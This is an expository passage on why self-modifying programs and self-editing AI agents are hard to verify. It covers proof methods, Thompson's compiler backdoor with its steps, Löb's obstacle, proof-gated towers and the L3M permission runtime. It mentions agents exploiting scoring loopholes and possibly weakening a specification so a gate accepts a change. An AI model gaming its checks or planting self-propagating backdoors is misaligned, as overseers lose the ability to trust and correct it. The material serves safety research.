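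Agent builders enforce rules more strictly than the CLOS designers, who mostly trusted programmers to read them. Ganesan's gate rejects any edit that changes even one byte of a kernel file, and the agents run in containers that don't include the kernel's code or the hidden scores. Java's designers similarly left the protection of class files to the operating system.

In all of these systems, the fixed parts are fixed only for the agent. People still change them, so the regress of improvers ends with people. Ganesan rewrote the scoring program for an astronomy problem four times, twice because agents had found loopholes in it.

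## Why is code that changes itself hard to verify?

The people who draw these boundaries also have to judge what a system will do after its next edit. The strongest assurance would be a proof that the edited program still does its job. Programmers have had methods for such proofs since the 1960s, but nearly all of them assume the program doesn't change while it runs.

### What an ordinary proof assumes

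The best-known method is Hoare logic, which Tony Hoare published in 1969. Its proofs consist of small statements like this one:

{x = 3} `x := x + 1` {x = 4}

Suppose that if x is 3 before a command runs, x is 4 afterwards. Here "x is 3" is the precondition and "x is 4" is the postcondition. To prove something about a longer program, a verifier chains such statements, using each command's postcondition as the precondition of the next.

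The chain breaks if an earlier command overwrites `x := x + 1` with `x := x - 1`, because the proof is then about a command that is no longer there. It also breaks if the text stays the same but the language changes. In Black, a program can assign a new `base-apply`, after which `(double 4)` may no longer give 8. Comparing the old and new text of `double` would not detect this, because its definition has not changed.

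The proof also assumes that the program starts from a state it set up itself. If someone updates a program while it is running, the new version inherits data and half-finished calls from the old one. Finally, the proof covers the program's source code, so it depends on a compiler or interpreter to execute that code correctly.

### Wand's theorem

Much everyday reasoning about programs consists of replacing one expression with another. In lecture slides, Grossman (2008) lists several tasks that depend on this, including simplifying code, making it faster, and checking it against a reference version. The replacement is safe everywhere if the two expressions are contextually equivalent. *ContextualEquivalence*, a chapter of the online textbook PLFA, defines this to mean that every context, or program with a hole in it, gives equivalent results whichever expression fills the hole. In most languages,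 `(+ 1 1)` and `2` are contextually equivalent as long as `+` means addition.

Mitchell Wand, who co-designed Brown, showed in his 1998 paper *The Theory of Fexprs Is Trivial* how badly reflection undermines this kind of reasoning. Fexprs are procedures that receive their operands as unevaluated code. Lisps of the 1960s and 70s had them, and 3-Lisp's reflective procedures are fexprs that also receive an environment and a continuation.

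Here is a fexpr in Kernel, a dialect of Scheme that Shutt (2010), in *Fexprs as the basis of Lisp function application*, designed around them:

```
($define! $compound?
  ($vau (code) env (pair? code)))

($compound? (+ 1 1))    ; true
($compound? 2)          ; false
```

The word `$vau` creates a fexpr. Its parameter `code` receives the operand as the programmer wrote it, and `pair?` tests whether this is an expression in parentheses. Therefore the context `($compound? □)`, where □ marks the hole, distinguishes `(+ 1 1)` from `2`, so the two are no longer contextually equivalent.

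Wand proved that the same thing happens to almost every pair of expressions. He worked with the lambda calculus, a minimal language of functions, and added two constructs, `fexpr` and `eval`. As Shutt restates it, an expression *S* is a variable, a function, an application of one expression to another, a fexpr, or a call to `eval`. There are three rules, in which *V* is an expression that needs no more work:

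- ((λx.*S*) *V*) becomes *S* with *V* in place of x. This is ordinary function application.
- ((fexpr *V*) *S*) becomes (*V* ⌈*S*⌉). The fexpr's procedure receives ⌈*S*⌉, a description of *S* as data.
- (eval ⌈*S*⌉) becomes *S*. The description turns back into running code.

The description ⌈*S*⌉ is a function that takes five handlers, one for each kind of expression. It calls the handler that matches *S* and passes it descriptions of *S*'s parts. A program can use this to find out what kind of expression *S* is and then examine its parts.

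Wand proved that two expressions in this language are contextually equivalent only if they are identical except for the names of their bound variables (function parameters). For example, λx.x and λy.y are equivalent, but two functions that do the same job are not equivalent if they differ in more than their parameter names.

The proof builds a context that tells the two expressions apart. If they differ in structure, a search inwards from the outermost part reaches a first place where they differ, where one might have an application and the other a variable. A procedure *D* can take a description, use the handlers to reach that place, and then stop if it finds an application or loop forever if it finds anything else. The context ((fexpr *D*) □) then finishes with one expression and never finishes with the other. If the expressions differ only in which variable they refer to, *D* can tell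 them apart by substituting a different marker for each variable on the way down. It can't detect a change in a parameter's name, because the description of a function keeps the parameter as a parameter without recording how it was spelled.

### What the theorem costs

An optimiser would normally replace `(+ 1 1)` with `2` to save an addition at run time. In a language with fexprs, it may see only this:

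`($lambda (f) (f (+ 1 1)))`

The replacement is harmless if a caller passes an ordinary procedure as `f`, but it changes the answer if the caller passes `$compound?`. The compiler can't tell whether the addition will take place, because that depends on what `f` is. Someone reviewing a change by hand has the same difficulty. Even to approve a simplified formula or a faster equivalent procedure, the reviewer has to rule out every fexpr that might receive the altered code.

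In Lisp, a program can detect even a renamed variable, because the code is a list containing the variable's name. Shutt's blog post *Explicit evaluation* (2013) shows that two Lisp source expressions are interchangeable in every context only if they match symbol for symbol.

Despite the theorem, it is still possible to prove things about a particular program. If the whole program is available and nothing in it inspects `(+ 1 1)`, the optimiser may replace that expression. But in a language with fexprs, the expression alone isn't enough to justify the replacement. Deep reflection in Java had a similar effect, since a programmer could no longer trust a private field without checking every library.

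Amin describes designers retreating from reflective languages to safer tools such as macros, which transform code before the program runs. Amin proposes instead that each change come with a proof. Lisp designers had abandoned fexprs in favour of macros around 1980, before Wand's paper, because fexprs made programs hard to analyse.

Wand's theorem is about programming languages, not language models, but a self-editing agent is always in the same position as `$compound?`, because the model reads the agent's source code as text. If someone tidies a tool's code without changing what the tool does, the model may still propose a different edit the next time it reads the file, perhaps because a comment that warned about a problem is gone. Tests of the tool can't show that such a change is harmless to the agent as a whole.

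### Shutt's reply

In ordinary Lisp, putting a quotation mark in front of code also turns it into data, and optimising compilers for Lisp work well. DAY (2012) notes in the forum thread *Is contextual equivalence of a language with quote and eval, like Scheme* that Wand credited Albert Meyer with observing that quotation and `eval` together cause the collapse, but Meyer wrote in a 1984 note that the combination seems safe in Lisp. His reason was that quotation acts when Lisp reads the program, and a program can't pass it to a procedure as a parameter.

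*Explicit evaluation* explains that, before the program runs, a preprocessor can replace the quoted expression `'(+ 1 2)` with instructions to build a list from the symbol `+` and the numbers 1 and 2. The compiler then knows exactly which pieces of text are data and can optimise all the rest. A fexpr prevents this because it can turn code into data at any time during the run.

Shutt argues that the collapse comes from how Wand set up the calculus. In Wand's language, every expression is due for evaluation unless something around it prevents that. Two expressions with the same value can therefore always end up in a place where evaluation stops and only their text counts. Shutt reverses the convention, so that an expression is inert data unless a marker requests its evaluation. In Shutt's notation, `[eval (+ 1 1) e]` is a request to evaluate `(+ 1 1)` in the environment `e`, and it proceeds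 like this:

1. The calculus evaluates only the operator, by looking up `+` in `e`. The operands stay as they are.
2. If `e` is the standard environment, the result is an ordinary procedure. Shutt treats an ordinary procedure as a fexpr inside a wrapper, and the wrapper adds evaluation markers to the operands.
3. The operands evaluate to themselves, and the addition gives 2.

If the operator had been `$compound?`, there would have been no wrapper, and its operand would have stayed as text. But once an expression has a marker, the surrounding code cannot block its evaluation. So `[eval (+ 1 1) e]` and `2` are interchangeable in every context, while the bare list `(+ 1 1)` and `2` are not.

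Shutt added a marker to Wand's language and changed nothing else, to show that the marker alone makes the difference. A marked expression is then interchangeable with its value, which is enough to avoid the collapse. Removing symbols, lists and environments from the full version, called vau calculus, leaves exactly the ordinary lambda calculus in which functions receive evaluated arguments.

Shutt doesn't dispute Wand's proof, and the theory is still trivial for source code without markers. Shutt's general principle is that any object fexprs can completely take apart is interchangeable only with an exact copy. Wand's fexprs can take apart every term in the language, so Shutt suggests that Wand's paper could have been called "The Theory of Reflection is Trivial". Kernel's fexprs can take apart source code, but not environments or the bodies of finished fexprs.

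The reply gives a precise way to state the two facts an optimiser depends on, that the expression will be evaluated and that `+` will mean addition when it is. The optimiser must still establish both facts for each program. A language designer can make this easier by limiting what can be inspected, as Bracha and Ungar recommended for other reasons.

A verifier also has more steps to work through in the more detailed calculus. In the script of a 2007 talk, Shutt (2015) gives the example of a program that adds 2 and 3 and squares the result. Reaching 25 takes three steps in the lambda calculus and twenty in vau calculus. The extra steps are the work of the Lisp interpreter, which the lambda calculus leaves out on the assumption that a compiler has already done it. The step counts don't measure how fast programs run.

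### Machine code that a program can overwrite

Wand's and Shutt's programs can read their code but can't alter it in place. Machine code can alter itself because computers store instructions as numbers in the same memory as data. *Certified self-modifying code* (Shao, Cai and Vaynberg, 2007) uses "self-modifying" broadly, for any program that loads, generates or changes code while it runs. Operating systems do this every time they start. Existing program logics couldn't handle such programs because they treated the code in memory as fixed.

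Shao and colleagues dropped this assumption and treated instructions as ordinary data. Before a statement about running the instruction at some address can apply, its precondition must specify which instruction is there. Take a made-up program of three instructions, where r is a register that starts at 0:

```
100:  store the instruction "add 1 to r" at address 104
104:  add 5 to r
108:  stop
```

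A proof based on this listing would conclude that r ends at 5, but it ends at 1. With the code included in the conditions, the proof goes as follows:

| Instruction that runs | True before | True after |
|---|---|---|
| the store at 100 | r = 0, and 104 holds "add 5 to r" | r = 0, and 104 holds "add 1 to r" |
| the addition at 104 | r = 0, and 104 holds "add 1 to r" | r = 1 |

A verifier can prove a different statement about address 104 for each instruction that might be there. The preconditions then determine which statement applies.

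This creates a new problem, because any instruction that writes to memory might now change code anywhere in the program. If every proof had to rule that out for every other part, large programs would be unmanageable. The solution comes from separation logic, an extension of Hoare logic in which *P* ∗ *R* means that *P* and *R* hold in separate regions of memory. Its frame rule allows this step:

from {*P*} *C* {*Q*}, conclude {*P* ∗ *R*} *C* {*Q* ∗ *R*}

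Code that needs only one region of memory leaves any separate region unchanged when it runs. Shao and colleagues developed a logic that keeps this rule when the regions contain code as well as data. A verifier can then prove one procedure correct, including the instructions it rewrites, without examining the rest of the program. They proved the logic sound in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. They also used the logic to verify several working programs, including a small boot loader, which copies an operating system into memory and jumps to it.

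The logic can't be used to predict what a program will write, so the person doing the proof must describe in advance, one by one or by a pattern, the instructions that may be at an address when the processor gets there. Code that arrives from outside, such as a tool a language model has just written, has no proof until somebody supplies one.

### A verified just-in-time compiler

A just-in-time compiler translates a program into machine code while the program runs, then jumps to the new code. Nobody can list every possible result in advance, because the compiler has to work for any program. Magnus Myreen, then at Cambridge, nevertheless verified such a compiler in 2010. It translated a small bytecode language, a compact set of instructions designed to be run by a program instead of a chip, into machine code for x86 processors.

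Myreen first had to describe accurately what an x86 processor does with changed code. The processor keeps copies of recent instructions in a cache, so after a program writes a new instruction to an address, the processor may still run the old one unless the program makes it fetch the code again. A proof based on memory alone would not account for this. Myreen's model of the processor includes the cache, and a Hoare logic on top of the model handles changing code and jumps to computed addresses.

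One version of the compiler translates the entire bytecode program at once, while the other translates each piece when the program first reaches it. The proof for the second version relies on an invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the run. The invariant is that every part of the code region contains either a correct translation of some bytecode or a short instruction sequence that calls the compiler. Translating one more piece preserves this condition, so it holds however many pieces the program needs. The final theorem is that running a bytecode program through the compiler gives the result required by the bytecode's definition. A proof assistant checked every step.

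Myreen's proof covers an unlimited number of generated programs because the compiler produces them all with one fixed translation scheme. Myreen knew what each bytecode instruction meant, what machine code the compiler would produce for it, and how the processor behaved. If the compiler could replace its translation scheme with a better one, the proof would hold only until the first replacement.

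Coding agents lack most of what made this proof possible. Their new code comes from a language model instead of a fixed scheme, so nobody can verify the generator once and trust everything it produces. They also have no counterpart to the bytecode's definition, which determined the correct result for every program. A verifier could still prove a property of a particular tool, such as that it never writes outside one directory, but nobody knows how to define "solves more software issues" precisely enough to prove it.

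### Updating a program while it runs

A live update replaces a running program with a different one, which may not have been written when the run began, whereas a just-in-time compiler only adds translations of a program that stays the same. Telephone exchanges and some servers need live updates because they can't stop for maintenance. Even if both versions have been proved correct, switching between them at the wrong moment can cause an error that neither would produce on its own.

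Suppose a payment program has this procedure:

```
transfer():
    amount = read_amount()
    write_log(amount)
    pay(amount)
```

In version 1, `read_amount` returns pounds and `pay` takes pounds. In version 2, both use pence, and `transfer` is unchanged. A customer asks to pay £50, and the update arrives while the program is writing the log. `amount` already holds 50, the value in pounds from the old `read_amount`, so the new `pay` sends 50 pence.

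In 1996, Deepak Gupta, Pankaj Jalote and Gautam Barua gave a general definition of a valid update. An update is valid if, after the switch, the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by running from the start. From then on, the program behaves as if the new version had always been running. They proved that no algorithm can decide, for all programs and all moments, whether an update would be valid.

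Code that changes itself is hard to verify because of the halting problem. Suppose the new version runs an arbitrary computation and enters its main loop only if that computation finishes. An update that puts the program straight into the main loop is valid only if the new version could have reached the loop by itself, so checking the update requires knowing whether the computation finishes. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every computation. Particular cases may still be easy, and Gupta, Jalote and Barua went on to give conditions that guarantee a valid update in a procedural language.

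Practical systems restrict when an update can happen. Most commonly, they wait until the program is not in the middle of any function that the update changes. Ksplice, a 2009 tool for patching a running Linux kernel, briefly pauses the machine and checks this for every thread. If any thread is inside an affected function, Ksplice tries again later. A function that is always in use may never be replaced this way.

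This rule would not have prevented the mistaken payment. While the program was writing the log, `read_amount` had finished and `pay` had not begun, so neither changed procedure was running. A stricter rule would also count `transfer` as affected, because it passes a value from one changed procedure to the other. Alternatively, programmers can mark safe places for the change, such as the top of the loop that waits for the next customer. Erlang, a language designed for telephone exchanges, keeps two versions of a module in memory. A process keeps running the old version until it makes a call that includes the module's name, so the programmer decides where the switch can happen.

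The simplest restriction is to restart the program after each change, and most self-editing agents rely on it. The Self-Improving Coding Agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine start each new version as a fresh process with no half-finished calls. But restarting doesn't clear the files on disk. If one version stores notes in a format that the next version reads differently, the next version can make the same kind of error as the payment program. Gödel Agent changes its code during a run, so it must also choose a safe moment for each change.

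### A compiler that doesn't follow its source code

A reviewer can read every line of a program and prove it correct, but the computer runs the compiler's output, which can behave very differently from the source. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, showed this in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, his 1984 lecture on receiving the 1983 Turing Award.

The argument starts from a harmless case. The C compiler is written in C. When it reads `\v` in a program, it has to produce 11, the code for the vertical tab character. Its source code can do this with a line that returns `'\v'`, but only if the compiler that compiles it already understands `\v`. The first time, a programmer has to write 11 instead. After installing the compiled version, the programmer can replace 11 with `'\v'`, and the new source compiles correctly. The number no longer appears in the source, but each compiler builds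 it into the next. Smith called this absorption in the case of 3-Lisp, whose interpreter used addition to implement addition.

An attacker can pass on something worse in the same way:

1. Change the compiler's source so that the compiler recognises the program that checks passwords at login. When it compiles that program, it adds a secret password that always works.
2. Add a second change, so that the compiler also recognises its own source code. When it compiles that, it inserts both changes into the new compiler. The inserted code has to reproduce itself, which is possible with the same trick as the Python line that prints itself.
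3. Compile this source and install the result as the official compiler.
4. Restore the original source code of the compiler.

Now the source code of both the login program and the compiler is clean. Anyone who rebuilds the compiler from that source still gets a compromised one, because the compromised compiler does the rebuilding. Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code can protect someone who uses untrusted tools. An attacker could plant the same kind of change in an assembler or the processor's microcode, where it would be even harder to find.

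David A. Wheeler developed a partial defence in the 2000s. The user compiles the suspect compiler's clean source with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and compilation always gives the same output for the same input, the final program should match the suspect compiler bit for bit. A hidden change would show up as a difference unless the second compiler contained a matching one, so the user still has to trust that an attacker has not compromised both.

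The frozen model acts as the compiler for an agent's prompts, but Wheeler's test doesn't work on it. The test needs a language definition that every correct compiler follows, and prompts have no such definition. Untampered models already respond differently to the same prompt, so a difference between two models would not show that someone had tampered with one of them.

An agent that writes its own successor is in the same position as the compiler. Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* that later versions of self-modifying agents can inherit flaws from earlier ones.

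## Can a system demand a proof before it changes itself?

A self-editing system might stop passing flaws to its successors if it had to prove something about each change before making it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the most ambitious design of this kind. A Gödel machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the rewrite useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, who constructed mathematical statements that refer to themselves.

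### Proving that a rewrite is useful

The machine starts with two pieces of software. One deals with the outside world and may be bad at its job. The other is a proof searcher, which tries out programs that generate proofs. The machine may rewrite either of them. The searcher works from axioms that the designer supplies:

- how each hardware instruction changes the machine's memory;
- what the machine's initial software is;
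- what the designer knows about how the environment responds to the machine's outputs;
- what counts as a reward or a cost, for example that the total reward rises by 3 whenever a certain input arrives.

The searcher can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, so every line follows from the axioms. It also writes a candidate program for rewriting the machine. An instruction checks whether the last line of the proof is the target theorem, which states that running the candidate now leads to higher expected reward than leaving the software as it is. If it is, the machine runs the candidate.

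Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 point for each puzzle it solves. Its present routine takes 10 steps per puzzle, and a candidate rewrite would use 100 steps to install a routine that takes 5. Keeping the present routine would earn 100 points, and switching would earn 180. To establish the target theorem, the proof must also show that waiting isn't worth more than 180 points, because the searcher keeps running if the machine leaves its software alone, and it may find a better rewrite. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is the best one available, relative to its axioms and resources.

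Such proofs are rarely available. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber notes that one could construct an environment where the machine never proves a target theorem. A real machine would also miss every improvement whose proof needed more time or memory than it had.

The axioms about the environment are a more practical obstacle. In the puzzle example, the designer knew exactly what earned a point and how long each routine took. For a coding agent, the axioms would have to describe which bug reports customers will send and how a language model will respond to a new prompt. Nobody has such axioms, which is why the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead of proofs.

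These limits did not worry Schmidhuber, who argued that if no proof exists that a rewrite is useful, people can't do much either. But people often adopt unproved improvements based on evidence, and the self-editing agents of 2025 and 2026 raised their scores without proving anything.

### The obstacle from Löb's theorem

A designer could instead require only a proof that each new version is safe. This is easier, but a problem remains if the new version will also use proofs to approve changes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A tiling agent can approve a successor with the same standards as its own, which can approve another, and so on, like a repeating pattern of tiles.

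The problem comes from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and let □φ mean "*T* proves φ". Löb's theorem states:

if *T* proves (□φ → φ), then *T* proves φ.

□φ → φ means that if *T* proves φ, then φ is true. Anyone who relies on *T* presumably believes this for every φ. According to the theorem, however, *T* can prove it only for the φ that *T* can prove anyway. If φ is a falsehood such as 0 = 1, then □φ → φ means that *T* never proves 0 = 1, and so that *T* is consistent. Gödel had already shown that *T* can't prove this.

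Now suppose an agent takes an action only after proving in *T* that the action is safe. It is considering a successor that follows the same rule, also using *T*. The argument goes as follows:

1. The agent can't list the successor's actions in advance. A successor worth building will find plans that the agent wouldn't have found.
2. The agent does have the successor's rule. For any action *a* that the successor takes, *T* proves that *a* is safe.
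3. To approve the successor, the agent must conclude that *a* really is safe. It therefore needs the statement "if *T* proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe", for every *a* the successor might take.
4. By Löb's theorem, *T* proves that statement only for actions that *T* already proves safe. If *T* proved it for every possible action, *T* would also prove every action safe, including the dangerous ones.

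The agent therefore cannot approve a successor that is exactly as careful as itself. It could still check the successor's actions one at a time, but then it would be doing the successor's work.

A stronger formal system partly solves the problem. Let *T*+1 be *T* with an extra axiom saying that whatever *T* proves is true. An agent that reasons in *T*+1 can approve a successor that reasons in *T*, but that successor can approve only a still weaker one. If the designers start with ten such axioms, each added on top of the last, the agent can replace itself ten times, and each version can prove less than the one before it.

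The problem also disappears if the checker never changes. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) describes an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with an updated version. It could require a proof that the update is safe until the next replacement, then compare the text to confirm that the replacement mechanism and proof checker are unchanged. People then have to establish only once, from outside the system, that the checker is sound. Most current agents have a similar fixed gate, but it runs tests instead of checking proofs. Löb's theorem becomes an obstacle only when the system may also rewrite the gate.

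### Paying with stronger assumptions

Fallenstein and Kumar wanted to allow updates that change the replacement mechanism too. They worked in higher-order logic (HOL), using the proof assistant HOL4. Their method keeps two copies of the logic. The user reasons in outer HOL, and inner HOL is that logic represented as data, much as each level of 3-Lisp's tower handles the code of the level below as data.

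Kumar and others had already proved that anything inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL, where a model is a way of assigning meanings to its symbols. Fallenstein and Kumar built one model in which each inner formula means the same as its outer counterpart. Their software, about 1,800 lines of code, generates a proof of this match for almost any formula a user supplies. Together, the two results let the user infer φ from "inner HOL proves φ".

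Gödel's theorem means that this requires an extra assumption. To build the model, outer HOL has to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinity so large that the usual axioms of set theory can't prove there is one. Proofs in inner HOL may not use that assumption. Outer HOL is therefore stronger than inner HOL, just as *T*+1 is stronger than *T*, and the method as it stands works only once.

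To repeat it, they count. Let *A*(*t*) be the assumption that there are *t* of these cardinals, each larger than the last. Let Safe(*t*, *v*) mean that version *v*, together with any later versions it permits, behaves safely for *t* updates. The system installs *v* only if it receives a proof in inner HOL of this statement:

for every *t*, if *A*(*t*), then Safe(*t*, *v*).

From the existence of that proof, outer HOL can conclude:

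for every *t*, if *A*(*t* + 1), then Safe(*t*, *v*).

The conclusion needs one more cardinal than the proof did, but installing *v* also uses up one update, so the two changes cancel out. Suppose the designers assume *A*(3) to show that the original system is safe for three updates. The first version it installs is then safe for two more updates, which makes three. The proof for that version assumes *A*(2) and shows in the same way that the next version is safe for one more. Every version can use the same rule as its predecessor because the rule covers all values of *t*, so the system no longer runs out of approvals.

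The designers still have to assume *A*(*t*) for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar show that this follows from the existence of an even larger infinity, a Mahlo cardinal, which set theorists assume fairly often. For an engineer, this assumption is probably less risky than trusting the hardware. The difficulty is writing a complete safety proof for every new version of an operating system. Fallenstein and Kumar automated one part of that proof and left building a self-modifying system for later.

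Fallenstein and Kumar also mention Milawa, an earlier theorem prover that can replace its entire proof checker. It requires a proof that every statement the new checker would accept was already provable with the old one. Löb's theorem doesn't block this, because Milawa only has to establish that the new checker adds nothing to its logic, not that the logic itself is true. New checkers can make proofs shorter or faster to check, but they can't prove anything new. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest that their own method could relax this restriction by requiring instead a proof that everything the new checker accepts is true.

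### Amin's gate

Amin would demand a proof before each change to a reflective language. Amin blames the trouble that Wand's theorem exposed on a lack of practical checking, not on reflection itself. In 1972, Robin Milner's theorem prover LCF introduced a pattern in which a small trusted program checks evidence produced by a large program that need not be trusted. That pattern now works on a large scale, and language models can write both the change and the proof.

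*Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by the chief architect of the Lean programming language and proof assistant, offers one sign that proofs are getting easier to obtain. De Moura reports that a general-purpose AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean and then proved the code correct for every possible input.

Amin's pattern has three components. The substrate is the system that changes. The proposer suggests a modification and supplies evidence for it, and may be a person, a language model or a search program. The gate checks the evidence and should be small, trusted and mechanical. Amin allows many kinds of gate, from a sandbox that records what a program does to a proof checker. In the main example, the substrate is a tower of interpreters modelled on Black:

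| Property | In Amin's tower |
|---|---|
| What changes | `base-apply`, the rule for applying a procedure to its arguments |
| Evidence | a proof that Lean's kernel, its small proof-checking program, accepts |
| Policy, which each change must satisfy | the change is a conservative extension |
| Guarantee, which holds after any number of changes | the language is still a conservative extension of the original |
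| Reflective depth, or whether the gate itself can change | yes, through the gate one level up |

A conservative extension adds new behaviour without changing any existing result. *lean-emerald*, Amin's simplified code for the tower, defines this precisely. Whenever the old rule applies *f* to some arguments and returns *v*, the new rule must also return *v*. The definition places no condition on calls that used to fail.

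Suppose a program at level 0 proposes the earlier change to `base-apply`, which makes `(2 3 4)` mean multiplication and leaves all other calls to the old rule. Amin calls the new rule `multn`. The proof that it is conservative has two cases:

- If the operator is a number, the old rule fails, because 2 is not a procedure. There is no earlier result to preserve.
- If the operator is anything else, `multn` runs the old rule and returns its result, so the two agree.

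The gate between levels 0 and 1 accepts the change, and the assignment to `base-apply` goes ahead. Next, a program proposes a wrapper that runs the current rule and doubles any number that comes out. The table compares the three rules, with the doubling added on top of `multn`:

| Expression | Original rule | `multn` | Doubling, with no gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(2 3 4)` | fails | 24 | 48 |
| `(+ 1 2)` | 3 | 3 | 6 |

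With the gate in place, the doubling never takes effect, and `(+ 1 2)` still gives 3. The gate refuses the change because nobody can supply a proof, so it doesn't have to detect what is wrong with the doubling. It would also refuse a harmless change that lacked a proof. In *lean-emerald*, Lean checks the proofs when it compiles the code, and the gate admits only changes it has an approval for.

Amin also proved that if a program runs successfully in the original language and doesn't itself use reflection, it gives the same answer after any series of changes the gate admits. A programmer can therefore keep relying on such a program without reading the changes, which was impossible in Black.

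### Who checks the policy?

The gate between levels 0 and 1 applies a policy, and that policy is data too. A program can replace it, but only through the gate between levels 1 and 2, which has its own policy. A program therefore can't weaken a rule and then exploit the weakness without passing a further check. The gates higher up the tower work the same way.

This works only if the tower starts in a good state. *lean-grey*, another of Amin's Lean towers, lets programs pick a replacement policy from a table prepared in advance. Amin proved that if every policy in the tower and the table accepts only conservative changes, then no program can break an existing result, however many levels it climbs, and the policies keep this property. The theorem fails without this condition. In Amin's counterexample, one level has a policy that accepts every change, and a program uses it to install a rule that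 makes the built-in procedures return 0.

Someone outside the tower therefore has to establish that all the initial policies are good. Amin suspects that no program inside the tower could verify this, since each level can check changes to the level below but not to its own. This would correspond to the obstacle for tiling agents, but Amin hasn't yet stated or proved it as a theorem.

The policy at every level is editable, but all the gates depend on the same Lean kernel, which no program in the tower can modify.

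### What the policy shuts out

Conservative extension is a sensible policy when a language's existing results are correct, but it also blocks corrections to wrong ones. Suppose the original language has a built-in procedure `february-days` that returns 28 for the year 2000, when the right answer is 29. A new rule that returned 29 would change the result of a call that used to succeed, so the gate would reject it for the same reason it rejects the doubling.

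Replacing the policy doesn't help if the guarantee is to be preserved. The theorem in *lean-grey* holds only when every available policy accepts only conservative changes, which rules out the correction. A programmer could add a second procedure that gives the right answer, but existing programs would still call the faulty one. To fix the faulty procedure itself, someone outside the tower has to correct the original language and restart from it.

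Self-editing agents would run into this often, because many of their useful edits correct existing behavior. Live-SWE-agent's script for replacing text is a conservative extension if it is added as an extra tool, but not if it replaces the standard command, because a call that used to report success would then produce a warning. The policy hardly makes sense for prompts, since a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time and there is no fixed result to preserve.

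The policy is also too permissive in one respect, because it protects only successful calls, and security often depends on calls that fail. Suppose a file tool reports an error whenever a program tries to write outside the project's directory. A change that allowed the write would remove this restriction, but it would still count as conservative if the language treats the refusal as a failed call, because every earlier success would stay the same.

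Amin's pattern allows other policies, such as requiring every result to agree with a written specification like the rules of the calendar. The correction to `february-days` would then pass, and the doubling would still fail because the specification for `+` requires 1 and 2 to make 3. But somebody has to write the specification, and no specification exists for most of what an agent does.

### Adding tools without adding permissions

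*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy that is easier to specify. L3M is a runtime for agents, built at Amazon and written in Lean, and its agents can write new tools for themselves. A new tool must not be able to do anything that the agent didn't already have permission to do.

A human writes the original grant, which lists an agent's permissions. When the agent starts, L3M creates a token for each permission. The network token, for example, contains the list of hosts the agent may contact. Every operation that touches files, the network or other programs takes a token as an argument, so code without the right token can't express the request. Text the model reads may persuade it to try something forbidden, but no text can create a token.

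Suppose an agent keeps opening files one by one to collect the comments marked TODO. It can write a short Lean program, `todos.lean`, that does the whole search. When the agent next starts, L3M checks the program in three ways:

1. The file must be a single expression in a restricted form of Lean, with nothing that would run code while L3M loads it. It may not use unsafe operations, create tokens or add axioms of its own.
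2. The program must declare which kinds of operation it uses, and its type prevents it from using others. The TODO search declares only file reading. If it also tried to fetch a web page, it would fail to compile.
3. The agent's tokens must cover everything the program declares. If the program declared network access and the agent had none, L3M would not offer it as a tool.

With a type checker, the agent doesn't have to write a separate proof. A person can also see what a tool might do by reading its declaration instead of its code. Java's designers followed a similar principle when they barred libraries from granting themselves permission to change final fields.

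### What is proved about L3M

Eisenach and colleagues state for each guarantee how far the proof goes. These are some of the main ones:

| Guarantee | What the proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| File tools stay inside the agent's directories | the text of the path | links that lead elsewhere, which L3M checks while running |
| No token exists without a permission | the creation of tokens at startup | forged tokens, which checks during compilation are meant to prevent |
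| A new tool adds no permissions | the operations that the program names directly | Lean's processing of the source, and the code that carries out the operations |
| A helper agent gets no more than its parent may give | grants that agents issue | later changes that a human makes to a grant |
| The agent can undo a file edit | restoring the old contents | whether Git, which stores them, returns what it saved |

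Each result concerns one check. Eisenach and colleagues argue that the checks together confine an agent, and they test this, but no theorem covers the whole runtime. For example, there is no proof that a malicious Lean file can't affect the computer while L3M is loading it. Eisenach and colleagues also trust the Lean kernel and compiler, six small files of C code, the Linux kernel, several standard programs and the company that supplies the model. One permission gives an agent an unrestricted shell, and the file and network guarantees don't apply to an agent with that permission.

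L3M performed worse under these restrictions. Eisenach and colleagues ran 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench with Claude Opus 5, allowing three attempts at each. With a shell and no review of its actions, L3M scored 41.7%. When they limited the agent to tools whose effects L3M could undo or had bounded in advance, the score was 27.0%. Without the tools the agent wrote for itself, it was 24.3%, a difference of one task. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, scored 59.5% with all its permission checks turned off, though Eisenach and colleagues attribute much of that gap to their own lack of tuning. So L3M gives a fairly strong assurance about self-written tools, but this experiment provides little evidence that the tools were useful.

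An agent could also try to improve L3M itself, which is written in Lean. A change that broke one of the proved guarantees wouldn't compile. But Eisenach and colleagues point out that the agent could instead weaken the theorem's statement or add an assumption, and the program would then compile. They conclude that someone other than the agent must control the specification. Amin's tower has a version of this rule, since a program can't change a policy without passing the gate above it.

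### Trusting the checker

Amin's tower and L3M both depend on Lean's kernel to reject false proofs, which it hasn't always done. Lean's notes for a July 2026 release describe a bug that could make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, even a false one. Patrick Hulin had found it with the help of a language model. Less than a week later, another release fixed a different bug of this kind, found by Ramana Kumar, who had worked on reflection in HOL. The August release fixed several more. Both *lean-emerald* and the published account of L3M use versions of Lean older than these fixes.

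These bugs are little reason to doubt ordinary proofs, because exploiting them generally takes deliberately constructed input. This is less reassuring for a self-editing agent, which writes both the change and the proof. If a training process or an archive favours changes whose proofs the kernel accepts, it favours those with faulty proofs as much as those with valid ones.

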